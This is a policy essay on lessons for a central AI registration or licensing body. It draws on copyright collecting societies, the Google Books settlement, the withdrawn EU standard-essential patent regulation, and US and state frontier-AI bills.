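# Lessons for a central AI licensing or registration body from clearinghouses that failed or stalled

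## What a clearinghouse is, and which AI oversight bodies would work like one

A clearinghouse is a central body that collects records or permissions from many parties so that others can deal with just one place. Songwriters founded some of the earliest ones in the nineteenth century to collect money from cafés and theatres that played their music. Libraries, phone makers and radio operators have since used similar bodies. Legislators and researchers now propose central bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) that would register AI developers, license the release of AI models, or hold records about them. Like copyright and radio offices, such a body would have to decide, among other things, who must file, what counts as one entry, who checks it and who pays. Many of the earlier bodies never opened, opened years late, or opened to few users. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a rights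 clearinghouse serves people who want to trade, while a regulator may face firms that would rather stay away.

### The arithmetic

Suppose 500 radio stations want to play songs by 20,000 songwriters. Without a central body, each station needs a copyright licence from every songwriter whose work it plays. If every station plays something by every songwriter, that makes 500 × 20,000, or 10 million contracts. With a central body, each station and each songwriter signs one contract with that body, which makes 20,500. In general, m users and n owners need up to m × n contracts without a central body and m + n with one.

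The number of direct contracts could be below that maximum. If each station plays the work of only 2,000 songwriters in a year, there would be one million, still almost fifty times the 20,500 needed with a central body. If each contract costs $50 to negotiate and file, the central body saves about $49 million, so it is worth having as long as it costs less than that to run.

The saving shrinks fast when either side is small, because m × n exceeds m + n only when (m − 1) × (n − 1) is greater than 1. Two users and two owners need four contracts with or without a middleman. One user facing five owners needs five contracts directly and six through a middleman, so the middleman only adds work. This matters for AI, where a single regulator may face about five developers.

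The count also leaves out the work that the central body takes on. A station that deals directly only has to find the owners of the songs it plays. A central body has to know who wrote every song in the collection, find out what each station played, and divide the money. If the 20,000 songwriters have written fifty songs each, the body starts with a million entries, and on many of them two or three co-writers will disagree about their shares.

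### Four families

Collective management organizations (CMOs) license copyright works for many owners. Composers, performers or publishers join a CMO, and a broadcaster or bar then buys a blanket licence, which covers every work in the collection. The CMO collects reports of what people played, matches each use to an owner and shares out the money. Having a single CMO in each field keeps the number of contracts down. If two CMOs split the songwriters in the example, all 500 stations have to sign twice. Some national laws therefore recognize CMOs as natural monopolies, meaning that one supplier can serve the market more cheaply than several. WIPO's *Collective Management of Copyright and Related Rights* (2022), a handbook from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, has a chapter on the resulting competition problems.

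Orphan works schemes allow the use of works that are still in copyright but whose owner is unknown or cannot be found, such as a museum photograph with no name on the back or a novel whose author died without traceable heirs. Without such a scheme, a library that copies an orphan work risks a lawsuit if the owner turns up. Canada and the United Kingdom let a public authority grant a copyright licence in the missing owner's place. The European Union lets libraries, archives and museums use the work themselves once they have recorded it in a central database. Both approaches require a diligent search, meaning a documented search for the owner, before anyone may treat a work as an orphan.

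In manufacturing, a patent pool lets several owners offer their patents together under one licence at one price and divide the income by a formula. A phone maker that implements a technical standard such as 5G has to use every patent the standard depends on, and dozens of firms own these standard-essential patents (SEPs). If thirty owners each ask for 1 percent of the price of a phone, the maker owes 30 percent. Owners can usually decline to join a pool, and if a pool holds only half the patents, the phone maker still has to negotiate for the other half.

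Spectrum administrators keep track of who transmits on which radio frequency, where, and at what power. Two nearby transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other, so a newcomer needs to know about all the existing users before transmitting. National regulators such as the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) handle most of this by issuing licences. In some shared bands, the FCC instead approves private companies to run databases. A device sends its location to a database, which checks it against the stations that the rules protect and returns a list of free channels. The newcomer gets an assurance about interference and doesn't have to pay a royalty.

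### Proposals for AI as of December 2026

Registration, licensing and evaluation are often confused in the debate about AI, but a legislature can adopt any of them without the others. Registration puts a developer or a model on an official list, which does not by itself grant permission. Under licensing, a firm may not develop or release a given model without official permission. Evaluation means testing a model, for example for how much it helps someone build a weapon, and judging the developer's safeguards. The results may feed into a licensing decision, prompt an emergency order, or only inform the public.

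*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a regime could move from requiring notice to requiring permission. Developers would first notify the government of a planned frontier training run, the months-long computation that produces one of the most capable general-purpose models. Later they would submit a risk assessment. Eventually they might have to wait for approval, as the operators of rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do.

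Members of the US Congress have proposed three major bills on frontier models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan sponsored the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require large developers to register and would license the independent organizations that verify their safety work, but it would not require a licence for the models. LegiScan's bill-tracking record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed the July version pending in House committees. Trahan has since released a revision without Obernolte's formal backing.

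Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing bill in the strict sense, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to a release that Targeted News Service carried.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, hold the models to government safety standards, and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and followed it with a discussion draft. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three current texts.

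None of the three is law, and any that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. A separate group of senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, was negotiating a bill in September that would also let the government block releases, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had published no text. The Trump administration reviews models under a voluntary, unpublished framework that *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) treats as licensing in practice. California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. The European Union's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems.

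The difference between MONITOR's approval and SAFE's power to block could matter a good deal in an understaffed office. A backlog delays a release if the developer must wait for approval, but it may let the model out if the government must step in to stop the release. Reviewers in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised a similar concern about an earlier proposal for a federal testing gate. They concluded that the gate would bind only in proportion to the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit. Administrative capacity here means the staff, money, data, legal powers and computer systems that a body needs to do its job on time.

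### How far the comparison carries

The contract count does apply to one part of what the bills propose, the sharing of records. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act, under which audit reports go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the federal Attorney General, and every state attorney general who opts in. If five developers each dealt separately with the Attorney General and all fifty states, there would be 255 reporting relationships (5 × 51). Routing everything through the Under Secretary would reduce that to 56. The saving is modest if each developer sends the same file to all 51 offices, but it grows once each state asks its own follow-up questions, in its own format and on its own schedule.

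Records about AI models are also scattered, much like records of song ownership. The developer knows what went into a model and how it did in internal tests. A cloud company may know how much computing the training used, an outside evaluator has its own results, and users may be the first to notice an accident. Belfield's proposal depends on matching such records against one another. For example, inspections of data centres should agree with the usage reports that auditors receive. This matching works only if all the parties use the same name for the same model. Music has had decades of trouble with this because one song can appear in different files under different spellings. AI has a similar problem because developers keep altering models after release. The July bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write criteria for when a modified model counts as substantially changed.

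The comparison weakens when it comes to compulsion. A songwriter joins a CMO to get paid. An AI developer gets little from registering except the right to carry on, so the July bill relies on penalties: up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the reporting rules, and up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order. Belfield would also make access to advanced chips depend on taking part. Rights clearinghouses can involve compulsion too. WIPO's handbook covers mandatory and extended collective management as well as voluntary. Under extended collective licensing, the law lets a CMO license the works of owners who never joined it, unless they object. A fine can make a firm file a report, but the regulator still has to find out whether the report is complete.

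The number of companies differs even more. Belfield estimated in 2024 that oversight could focus on five to ten companies, each able to do a frontier training run only once or twice a year, and the Institute for Security and Technology counted roughly five frontier labs in June 2026. The July bill is similarly narrow. It defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, but only developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to register. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an outside verifier.

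The difficulty would therefore lie in examining each case closely, so lessons about handling millions of entries transfer poorly. A short list also gives each firm more weight. The collection hardly suffers if one songwriter in 20,000 stays out, but a register of five developers would miss a fifth of the field if one did. The list's length is also partly a forecast. Belfield's estimate assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing at a few visible sites, and he acknowledges that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would undercut it. The July bill would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds by rule, which would keep the list short as more firms reach the current ones.

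The hardest difference is that a CMO decides who already owns a song, while an AI licensing body would have to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, which requires predicting harm. Contracts and registrations usually settle ownership, rival claimants have every reason to point out mistakes, and a CMO that pays the wrong person can often correct the payment later. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. No existing record can settle whether a model poses such a risk. The developer knows most about the model and profits from its release, and nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public.

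Spectrum administration comes closest to this kind of judgement, since it too estimates harm to third parties before it happens. But engineers can calculate how far a signal of a given power will reach, and evaluators of AI models have no comparable formula. A registry of developers, or an office that receives incident reports and passes them on, would work much like a clearinghouse. An office that approves releases would also need orderly records, but would otherwise be more like a medicines regulator. The July bill would have the new Under Secretary keep the registry, receive incident reports and license the verifiers, and would leave emergency orders to the Secretary of Commerce. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the Under Secretary's post.

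### Four ways of stalling

It helps to distinguish four kinds of failure. Some bodies were never agreed because the legislators or owners who had to consent did not. The US Congress, for example, considered orphan works bills in 2006 and 2008 and enacted neither. Other bodies were abandoned after their backers had agreed to build them and started work. The music industry gave up in 2014 on the Global Repertoire Database, a planned worldwide record of who owns which songs. Some bodies arrive years late. The European Union's database of medical devices was due in 2020, but its first parts became compulsory only in 2026. Others open but are hardly used, as happened with the European Union's orphan works database after 2014.

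Each label needs its own test. Lateness has to be measured against a published date, and low use against an estimate of how many people could have used the service. A register with five entries is complete if only five firms qualify. A bill still before a committee has not stalled. The labels also point to different weaknesses. We can learn little about computer systems from a scheme that nobody agreed to, because nobody built any, while a late database may have had full political support but too few engineers. Abandoning a body can also be the right decision, if it would have cost more than the contracts it saved.

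Explaining why some databases failed requires comparing them with ones that worked. Suppose nine of ten failed databases relied on voluntary filing. If nine of ten successful databases did too, then half the voluntary databases and half the compulsory ones failed, which gives no reason to blame voluntary filing. If only two of the ten successful databases did, then nine of eleven voluntary databases failed, compared with one of nine compulsory ones, and voluntary filing becomes a much more plausible cause.

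There are too few real cases, and they differ too much, for percentages of this kind, so it is more useful to compare pairs that attempted a similar job. The Global Repertoire Database and the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a US body that grew out of the Music Modernization Act of 2018, both set out to record who owns musical works, but only the Collective opened. It had a statute behind it, streaming services had to pay its running costs, and it covered only one country's licences, while the Global Repertoire Database aimed to cover the whole world. Any of these differences, or others, could explain why only the Collective opened.

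## Choosing between a register, a licence and a one-stop office

The two music databases at least had a clear core job, but legislators have not yet agreed what a central AI body should do. It could list developers, grant or refuse permission to release models, collect accident reports, or do all of these from one office. The choice determines whom the body must hire and what it can force companies to hand over, so legislators have to make it before they decide on budgets or software.

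### What each tool needs

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as ways of regulating AI in the United States. It considers whether the technology needed for compliance exists and whether the government has the people and authority to run each scheme. It also considers whether full compliance would reduce the harm that lawmakers had in mind, which a workable scheme may still fail to do.

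Disclosure laws, which require developers to publish information, are the easiest to enact because an agency with little expertise can demand everything relevant. Problems arise when the law requires something nobody can produce, such as a reliable account of why a large model gave a particular answer. Someone also has to check what developers publish. In 1994, as official food sampling declined, Congress's auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 US nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry.

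Under registration, the information goes to the government, which may keep it confidential. Experience with a US register suggests that collecting complete information is difficult, even from government agencies. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to list their own uses of AI. At most half of the agencies known to use AI published a list, and Customs and Border Protection at first left out the facial scanning it runs on travellers because it did not class the scanning as AI.

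The other register is a federal database where sponsors must file the results of clinical trials. In one sample, almost 55 percent of trials broke the reporting rules. Late filers risked fines of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided punishing anyone.

An AI register also has to define which models it covers. Proposals often use training computation as a proxy for danger, but Guha and colleagues point out that smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. Firms also design around thresholds. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, Nvidia made a slower one for China that fell just under the limit. A low threshold covers too many models for anyone to read the filings. The model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosted more than 120,000 models when the article by Guha and colleagues appeared.

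The July version of the FRONTIER Act avoids that flood by using a developer's revenue and spending as criteria, but these could miss a small company with a dangerous model. OpenAI was little known to the public before it released ChatGPT.

Licensing has all these problems and also needs a standard for approval. Car regulators can design a crash test because they know how people use cars, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Lawmakers must also decide which updates to a model need a new licence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had approved 950 medical devices containing AI by August 2024, has begun to let manufacturers describe some future changes in advance so that the first approval covers them. Guha and colleagues doubt that this would work for frontier models, whose uses are far broader. They also worry that licensing would protect large incumbents, which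 can afford the paperwork and the lobbying.

Audits need agreed standards, or auditors will often reach different results. Health inspectors looking at identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time on whether to cite a major violation. New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of hiring software, then delayed enforcement twice as companies asked what the audit had to contain. Auditors must also have full access to the system and be independent of the company that pays them.

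Guha and colleagues would start with incident reporting, which takes little capacity to set up and lets regulators see which harms are real. Some of their doubts are now out of date. In an appendix, they find ChatGPT's answers about biological weapons much like what Wikipedia offers, but that comparison dates from the time of GPT-4 and is weak evidence about frontier models in late 2026. But their evidence of unfiled reports and uncollected fines doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

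### The case for registering first

Governments register companies, cars and surnames without first deciding that they are dangerous. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that frontier models should also have a register, because officials cannot regulate models they don't know about. The proposal goes back to a 2023 article she wrote with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Cuéllar is also one of Guha's co-authors, so the two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest.

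A developer would report how much computing and data it used in training, how many parameters (the numerical values a model learns) the model has, where the data came from, what tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. It would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard. The filing would stay confidential, and developers would face penalties for fraud or omissions.

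The 2023 proposal set the threshold just above the largest model of the time, GPT-4. Hadfield says this point was chosen because the government's knowledge ended there, and that it was not a claim about where danger begins. This partly answers the complaint that registration criteria don't track risk, since a register meant to inform officials can include harmless models and still be useful. But it must not miss whole categories, and a size threshold will do that if smaller models become dangerous. Hadfield expects the threshold to move.

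To enforce registration, she would penalise commercial buyers who fail to check that a model is registered, much as employers are penalised if they fail to check that a recruit may legally work. Foreign developers would then have to register before they could sell their models. If one developer disclosed a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, the government could quickly halt the use of the affected models by suspending their registrations.

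This "off-switch" makes the register much more powerful but also much harder to run. To end a model's sales, a government needs a standard, evidence that the model fails it, and a route of appeal, which are most of the things that make licensing difficult. The remaining difference is whether the developer has to wait or the government has to step in, as in the contrast between the MONITOR and SAFE bills. Hadfield's own precedents also blur the line between registration and licensing. She lists pesticides among the products that US law requires companies to register, but Guha and colleagues note that the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a pesticide's costs and benefits before registering it, so the scheme works like licensing.

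Hadfield suggests that a customer's software might check a model's status every time it sends the model a request. A register that worked 99.9 percent of the time would still be down for almost nine hours a year, and the law would have to say whether customers could keep using models during an outage. She leaves open whether a business that downloads a model and runs it only for itself should have to check. Checks by buyers would expose a missing entry, which the clinical trials database did not do, but buyers could not tell whether a developer's account of its own safety tests was complete.

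Hadfield makes a separate case for registering AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as ordering stock or signing contracts with little supervision. If an agent breaks a contract with a supplier, the supplier needs to know whom to sue. Companies name a person and an address in a public record so that anyone can serve them with legal papers. An agent register would similarly link each agent to a person or firm responsible for it. If legislators let agents own property and be sued in their own right, the register would also have to show what assets they hold.

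A register of frontier developers and a register of agents would be run so differently that putting them in one office would save little more than rent. The developer register might have five entries, which a small team could read closely. The agent register could have millions, and would need automated filing and the kind of identity checks that music databases have struggled with. The agent register would also have to be public, while Hadfield wants the model filings kept confidential.

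She mainly wants the model register to help the government learn. Its staff would see filings from every developer in the market, build expertise, and form what she calls the "seed crystal" of any later regulator. The duties would grow as the staff learned more about the subject. The European Commission tried the opposite order with patents, putting the duties before the expertise.

### Six new jobs for a trademark office

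Companies that own standard-essential patents usually promise to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. Nobody has defined those terms precisely, and owners and manufacturers often end up in court over them. Owners declare thousands of patents essential, and manufacturers complain that they can't tell which ones really are or what the royalties will total.

In April 2023 the Commission proposed a regulation to fix this, which would put the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) in charge. EUIPO registers trademarks and designs and runs the EU's orphan works database, but it had never handled patents. Erixon, Guinea and Pandya, in *The Proposed EU Regulation for Standard Essential Patents*, list six new responsibilities: a register and database, lists of approved evaluators and conciliators, checks on whether patents were essential, a procedure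 for settling FRAND terms, training for evaluators and conciliators, and a process for estimating the total royalty for a standard.

A patent owner would have had to register its patents before it could claim royalties for their use or ask a court to stop a manufacturer's sales. Evaluators would have checked whether patents were essential to the standard, and experts would have given a non-binding opinion on the total royalty for the standard within 90 or 150 days. An owner who wanted to sue in the EU would first have had to go through conciliation at EUIPO, which could last nine months. Either side could have rejected the conciliator's proposed terms, and the case could then have gone to court.

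The Commission argued that a public record and a known total price would make licensing more predictable and cut the cost of disputes, especially for small firms. It cited a 2010 study in which the highest royalty rates that owners had published, covering about 60 percent of declared patents, added up to 14.8 percent of a product's price. Supporters could also argue that litigants shop around for a favourable court because judges differ, and that only legislation can give them one set of rules. *Restoring Balance in SEPs Governance*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's patent law blog, describes judges applying the EU's leading ruling on FRAND disputes in fundamentally different ways, even within Germany.

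Erixon and his co-authors, who work at a think tank that campaigned against the proposal, replied that nobody had shown that manufacturers paid anything like 14.8 percent. They counted about 60 lawsuits a year over essential patents in Europe, compared with roughly 330 over other patents, and noted that most large carmakers had already taken licences through Avanci, a patent pool. They also warned that manufacturers could use the conciliation stage to put off paying.

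Other critics had less of a stake in royalty rates. Klaus Grabinski, president of the Unified Patent Court, feared that requiring owners to register before they could sue might breach the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The head of ETSI, the telecoms standards body that already collects declarations of essential patents, objected to a second set of records. Two other European standards bodies warned that overlapping databases would confuse users. EUIPO's own executive director, Christian Archambeau, said "we will never have the competency in patents".

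The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises on EU legislation, asked for proper staffing and a way to appeal against EUIPO's decisions. According to the European Parliament's history of the file, *Standard essential patents (SEP) regulation*, the legal affairs committee backed the proposal in January 2024 by 13 votes to none, with 10 abstentions. The full Parliament backed it on 28 February by 454 votes to 83, with 78 abstentions. MEPs tightened the rules on the qualifications and impartiality of evaluators. They also gave EUIPO a free licensing help desk to run for small companies.

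The Council, where national governments vote, never adopted a position. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed regulation because it saw "no foreseeable agreement".

Patent owners welcomed the decision and licensees criticised it. Pinsent Masons' *EU standard-essential patent reforms could be resurrected* reports that Stéphane Séjourné, the Commission's executive vice-president for industrial strategy, told MEPs that parts of the plan could return. He gave Parliament and the Council six months to offer opinions. In May 2025 nine governments, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain, asked for discussions to continue, but the Commission formally withdrew the text in October. In November MEPs voted to continue a lawsuit asking the EU Court of Justice to annul the withdrawal, and a summary of their case came out in January 2026.

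It is hard to say which of the jobs lost the proposal its support in the Council, though they attracted different opponents. Royalty opinions and conciliation alarmed the big patent owners, the register annoyed the standards bodies, and the bar on suing worried a judge. Dropping the price-setting would have removed some of the resistance, but a compulsory register on its own would still have met the objection about access to the courts. The blog post suggests going much further and relying on voluntary transparency, building on a European Patent Office dataset that links patents to standards documents. Patent owners could ignore a voluntary scheme without penalty, which is the weakness the compulsory register was supposed to fix.

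An AI register of the kind Hadfield describes would face the same tension. Developers could not sell an unregistered model, just as patent holders could not have enforced an unregistered patent under the Commission's proposal. The same penalty that gets people to file makes them fight the law. The Commission also seems to have treated EUIPO's experience of running a register as enough preparation for judging patents and prices. An office that is good at processing developers' filings may be just as unprepared to judge whether a model is safe.

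### One office or several

Guha and colleagues argue against a single AI regulator for the United States. At least eight federal agencies already oversee some use of AI. The FDA covers medical devices, the Department of Transportation self-driving cars, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission hiring tools. A new agency would have to absorb their powers or coordinate with all of them. It would also compete with them for staff, and fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs went into government in 2022. Guha and colleagues concede that registers scattered across agencies make it harder to spot trends. Their objection is strongest against an office responsible for every use of AI. None of the eight agencies focuses mainly on the training of general-purpose models, so an office that dealt only with frontier developers would take much less away from them.

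Meanwhile, the states have by default split the work among several offices, with incident reports going to an emergency agency in California and a financial regulator in New York. AEI describes the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's account of how it will assess and limit severe risks. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their frameworks. It also requires critical safety incidents to be reported to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and the same office receives regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for an incident report and places oversight in a new office within the Department of Financial Services.

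The burden on developers of reporting to several states is probably small. Suppose each of five developers has ten reportable incidents a year and spends 40 hours rewriting each report for every additional state. With three states, each developer would spend 800 extra hours a year, for a total of 4,000. At $300 an hour, the total is $1.2 million a year, which companies of this size would hardly notice. The burden would matter more if all fifty states had such laws or if the laws covered small firms.

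Duplication may cost the governments more. If an office needs five specialists to assess a report of, say, a model that helped someone with a cyberattack, three separate offices need fifteen. These specialists are scarce, and a shared office could manage with five or six. Because the deadlines differ, New York might also receive a hurried first account of an incident and California a fuller one twelve days later. Unless both offices use the same reference for the incident, anyone who combines their files could count it twice.

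Separate offices provide some backup, because if one state cuts its staff or loses interest, another still has the report. A compromise would be a single filing point that passes each report to every office entitled to it and leaves the follow-up to those offices, much as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would do with audit reports. But stronger state laws would survive the current federal bills, so a national office would become one more recipient unless the states agreed to accept the federal filing.

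A legislature can also combine some functions in one office and keep others apart. Drawing on Guha and colleagues, on Hadfield and on the patent proposal, the requirements of each look roughly like this:

| Function | Staff | Data | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of frontier developers and models | A small team that can interpret the thresholds, chase missing filings and check some of them | Developer's identity, computing and data used in training, tests run, known risks, a stable name for each model | To require filings and updates, inspect, and fine; to penalise buyers who don't check and suspend entries, if the register is to act as an off-switch |
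| Register of AI agents | Mostly software engineers, with some staff for disputed identities | The person or firm answerable for each agent, and an address for legal papers | To require registration and cancel it, alongside a law saying who is liable |
| Public disclosure | People who know what to ask for and can test samples for accuracy | Performance and safety results in a common format | To compel publication and punish false statements, with protection for trade secrets |
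| Incident reporting | Analysts who can judge urgency quickly | Reports that share one definition of an incident and refer to registered model names | To set deadlines, demand further details and share reports with other agencies |
| Oversight of auditors | Specialists who can write standards and re-check auditors' work | Audit files, and access to the systems audited | To approve and remove auditors, and to guarantee them access to developers' systems |
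| AI licence | Evaluators who can judge a model before release, and lawyers for appeals | The model itself, full test results, plans for updates | To ban unlicensed release, set safety standards, and suspend or revoke a licence |
| Price opinions and conciliation, as in the patent proposal | Conciliators and evaluators with long experience of the trade | Comparable contracts, many of them confidential | To make the parties attend before they can go to court |

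## Securing the legal authority to act for everyone

A songwriter who joins a collective management organization agrees to its terms, but a central body usually has to bind people who never signed up, such as authors who have never heard of it and AI developers who would rather have no regulator. In 2011 a US judge stopped a large book-licensing scheme because its founders lacked the authority to act for absent copyright owners, and in 2016 the EU's highest court found a similar fault in a French scheme.

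### The Book Rights Registry

In 2004 Google announced that it would scan the collections of major research libraries. By 2011 it had copied more than 12 million books, including millions still in copyright, without asking the copyright owners. Authors and publishers sued in 2005. The two sides proposed a settlement in 2008 and revised it a year later after hundreds of objections. Judge Denny Chin's opinion in *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc* (2011) summarizes the 166-page revised version.

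The proposed settlement would have let Google keep scanning books and sell advertising, subscriptions and online access to whole books. A new Book Rights Registry would have kept a database of copyright owners and paid them 63 percent of the revenue. Authors and publishers would have had equal numbers of seats on its board. Google was to provide $34.5 million to launch the Registry and notify owners. An independent trustee would have managed unclaimed books and their prices. The Registry could have spent money left unclaimed for five years on finding the owners, and after ten years could have given it to literary charities.

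Google would have needed the owner's permission before displaying a book still in print, but it could have sold an out-of-print book immediately and stopped only if the owner objected. This opt-out rule made the Registry valuable because the owners of old books are the hardest to find. An opt-in scheme would have left out many of the books it was supposed to bring back.

The court received about 500 submissions, mostly hostile, and some 6,800 owners opted out. One woman described a memoir her grandfather had self-published in 1988. Google would probably have failed to trace a publisher and treated the book as unclaimed, although the family knew the copyright belonged to his three daughters. The US Department of Justice warned that only Google would be able to sell a complete collection, since any rival that copied unclaimed books would still risk a lawsuit. France and Germany objected on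 behalf of their authors.

Chin refused to approve the settlement in March 2011. He accepted that the public would benefit and that the parties had negotiated in good faith. He also rejected the complaint that owners had not been told, since the parties had sent more than 1.26 million notices in 36 languages. But he objected that the deal went far beyond the lawsuit. The authors had sued over scanning and the display of short extracts, and a settlement could release Google from liability for that. This one would also have let Google sell whole books in future. Owners who stayed silent would have granted a copyright licence, whereas in an ordinary class action they would give up a claim for damages. The Laboratorium's *Inside Judge Chin's Opinion* (2011), a post on a law blog, observed that almost all of his objections had force only against the part of the deal covering future conduct.

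Judge Chin thought Congress, rather than private parties with their own interests, should decide who looks after books with missing owners, on what terms and with what safeguards. Google and the plaintiffs had little reason to search hard for owners, because Google could sell the books that stayed unclaimed. The Supreme Court had also held that adapting copyright to new technology was generally a job for Congress. He did not treat the failure of orphan works bills in 2006 and 2008 as a reason for a court to act instead. Protests from abroad against the Google Books settlement gave him a further reason to leave the matter to legislators.

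There is a good argument for the settlement. Congress had already had years to act, and the settlement would have given readers, including blind readers, access to millions of books. Leaving the matter to Congress in practice meant having no scheme, because Congress passed no orphan works law afterward.

Chin suggested that the parties switch to opt-in, but they never agreed on a new version. The publishers settled separately with Google in 2012. In 2013 Chin ruled that the scanning and the short extracts were fair use, which needs no permission, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. Google kept its search service, and the Registry never opened.

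### French books and a British application

France's legislature passed a law in March 2012 covering books published in France before 2001 that were no longer on sale. The national library listed them in a public database. If neither the author nor the publisher objected within six months of a book's listing, a collective management organisation called SOFIA gained the right to license a digital edition. SOFIA had to offer the licence first to the original publisher, for a renewable term of ten years.

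Two authors, Marc Soulier and Sara Doke, challenged the decree that put the law into effect. A French court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Soulier and Doke* (2016) that EU copyright law did not allow the scheme. According to the court's own summary, *Judgment in Case C-301/15* (2016), an opt-out scheme can still treat silence as consent if every author learns of the planned use and of the means to prevent it. France had relied on a six-month publicity campaign of press advertisements, web banners and an online mailing, and there was no evidence that this had reached each author individually.

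After the six months, an author could leave only with the publisher's agreement or proof that he alone held the rights. The court also said that authors must be able to leave without such formalities.

Individual notice is hard to give in the cases these schemes exist for, where the author cannot be found. Google's notices satisfied an American judge, but they would not have reached the owner of every forgotten book. In 2019, EU legislators addressed the problem with a new copyright directive that expressly allowed extended collective licensing, with safeguards for owners who had not joined.

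That came too late for Britain, where rules made in 2014 let a collective management organization apply to license the works of non-members. The Intellectual Property Office's *Management of copyright (Orphan Works and Extended Collective licensing)* (2020) reviewed the rules and found that the office had never authorized an extended licence. The Copyright Licensing Agency, which licenses copying from books and magazines, had applied and then withdrawn, mainly because the French case had put the legal basis in doubt. The agency and its members had spent more than £100,000, mostly on staff and advertising, whereas the government had expected applications to cost business about £10,000 a year. The office recommended keeping the rules in the hope that the law would change.

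Nobody ever used the British scheme. Its weakness was that the first applicant would have had to pay to test whether the whole scheme was lawful. The government could have asked for a court ruling first, or shared the cost of the first application.

A regulator of five frontier developers can write to each of them by name, so notifying them is no obstacle. Notice would matter again for a register of millions of AI agents if the law treated their owners' silence as agreement.

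### When competitors run the body

A clearinghouse run by its own members also risks breaking antitrust law. ASCAP, which composers and publishers founded in 1914, sells one blanket licence at one price on behalf of songwriters who would otherwise compete with each other. Broadcasters set up a rival, BMI, in 1939. The Justice Department sued both for restraining competition, and in 1941 both accepted consent decrees, which are court orders whose terms the two sides negotiated.

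The decrees, with later amendments, still govern ASCAP and BMI. Members can license their songs directly. The societies have to offer a licence to any broadcaster or venue that asks and treat similar customers alike. If the two sides can't agree on a fee, a federal judge sets a reasonable one, for ASCAP since 1950 and for BMI since 1994. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that the blanket licence was not automatically illegal price fixing, partly because no songwriter alone could sell access to a whole repertoire. Lower courts then upheld the licence. The Justice Department has twice in recent years considered changing the decrees and decided not to. A clearinghouse run by competitors can therefore last 85 years, but these two have done so under a judge's supervision.

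AI developers that want to coordinate the pace of their work are in a weaker position, because a joint slowdown mainly delays a product, while a blanket licence gives customers something they could not otherwise buy. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the leading companies to slow down together and make their systems safer. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California.

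The plaintiffs say the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would break section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. They want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of all paying subscribers. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint contains no leaked documents. It describes a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and the plaintiffs do not accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns.

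Amodei had written that the government should issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies need not wait for one, and his colleague then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew the risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

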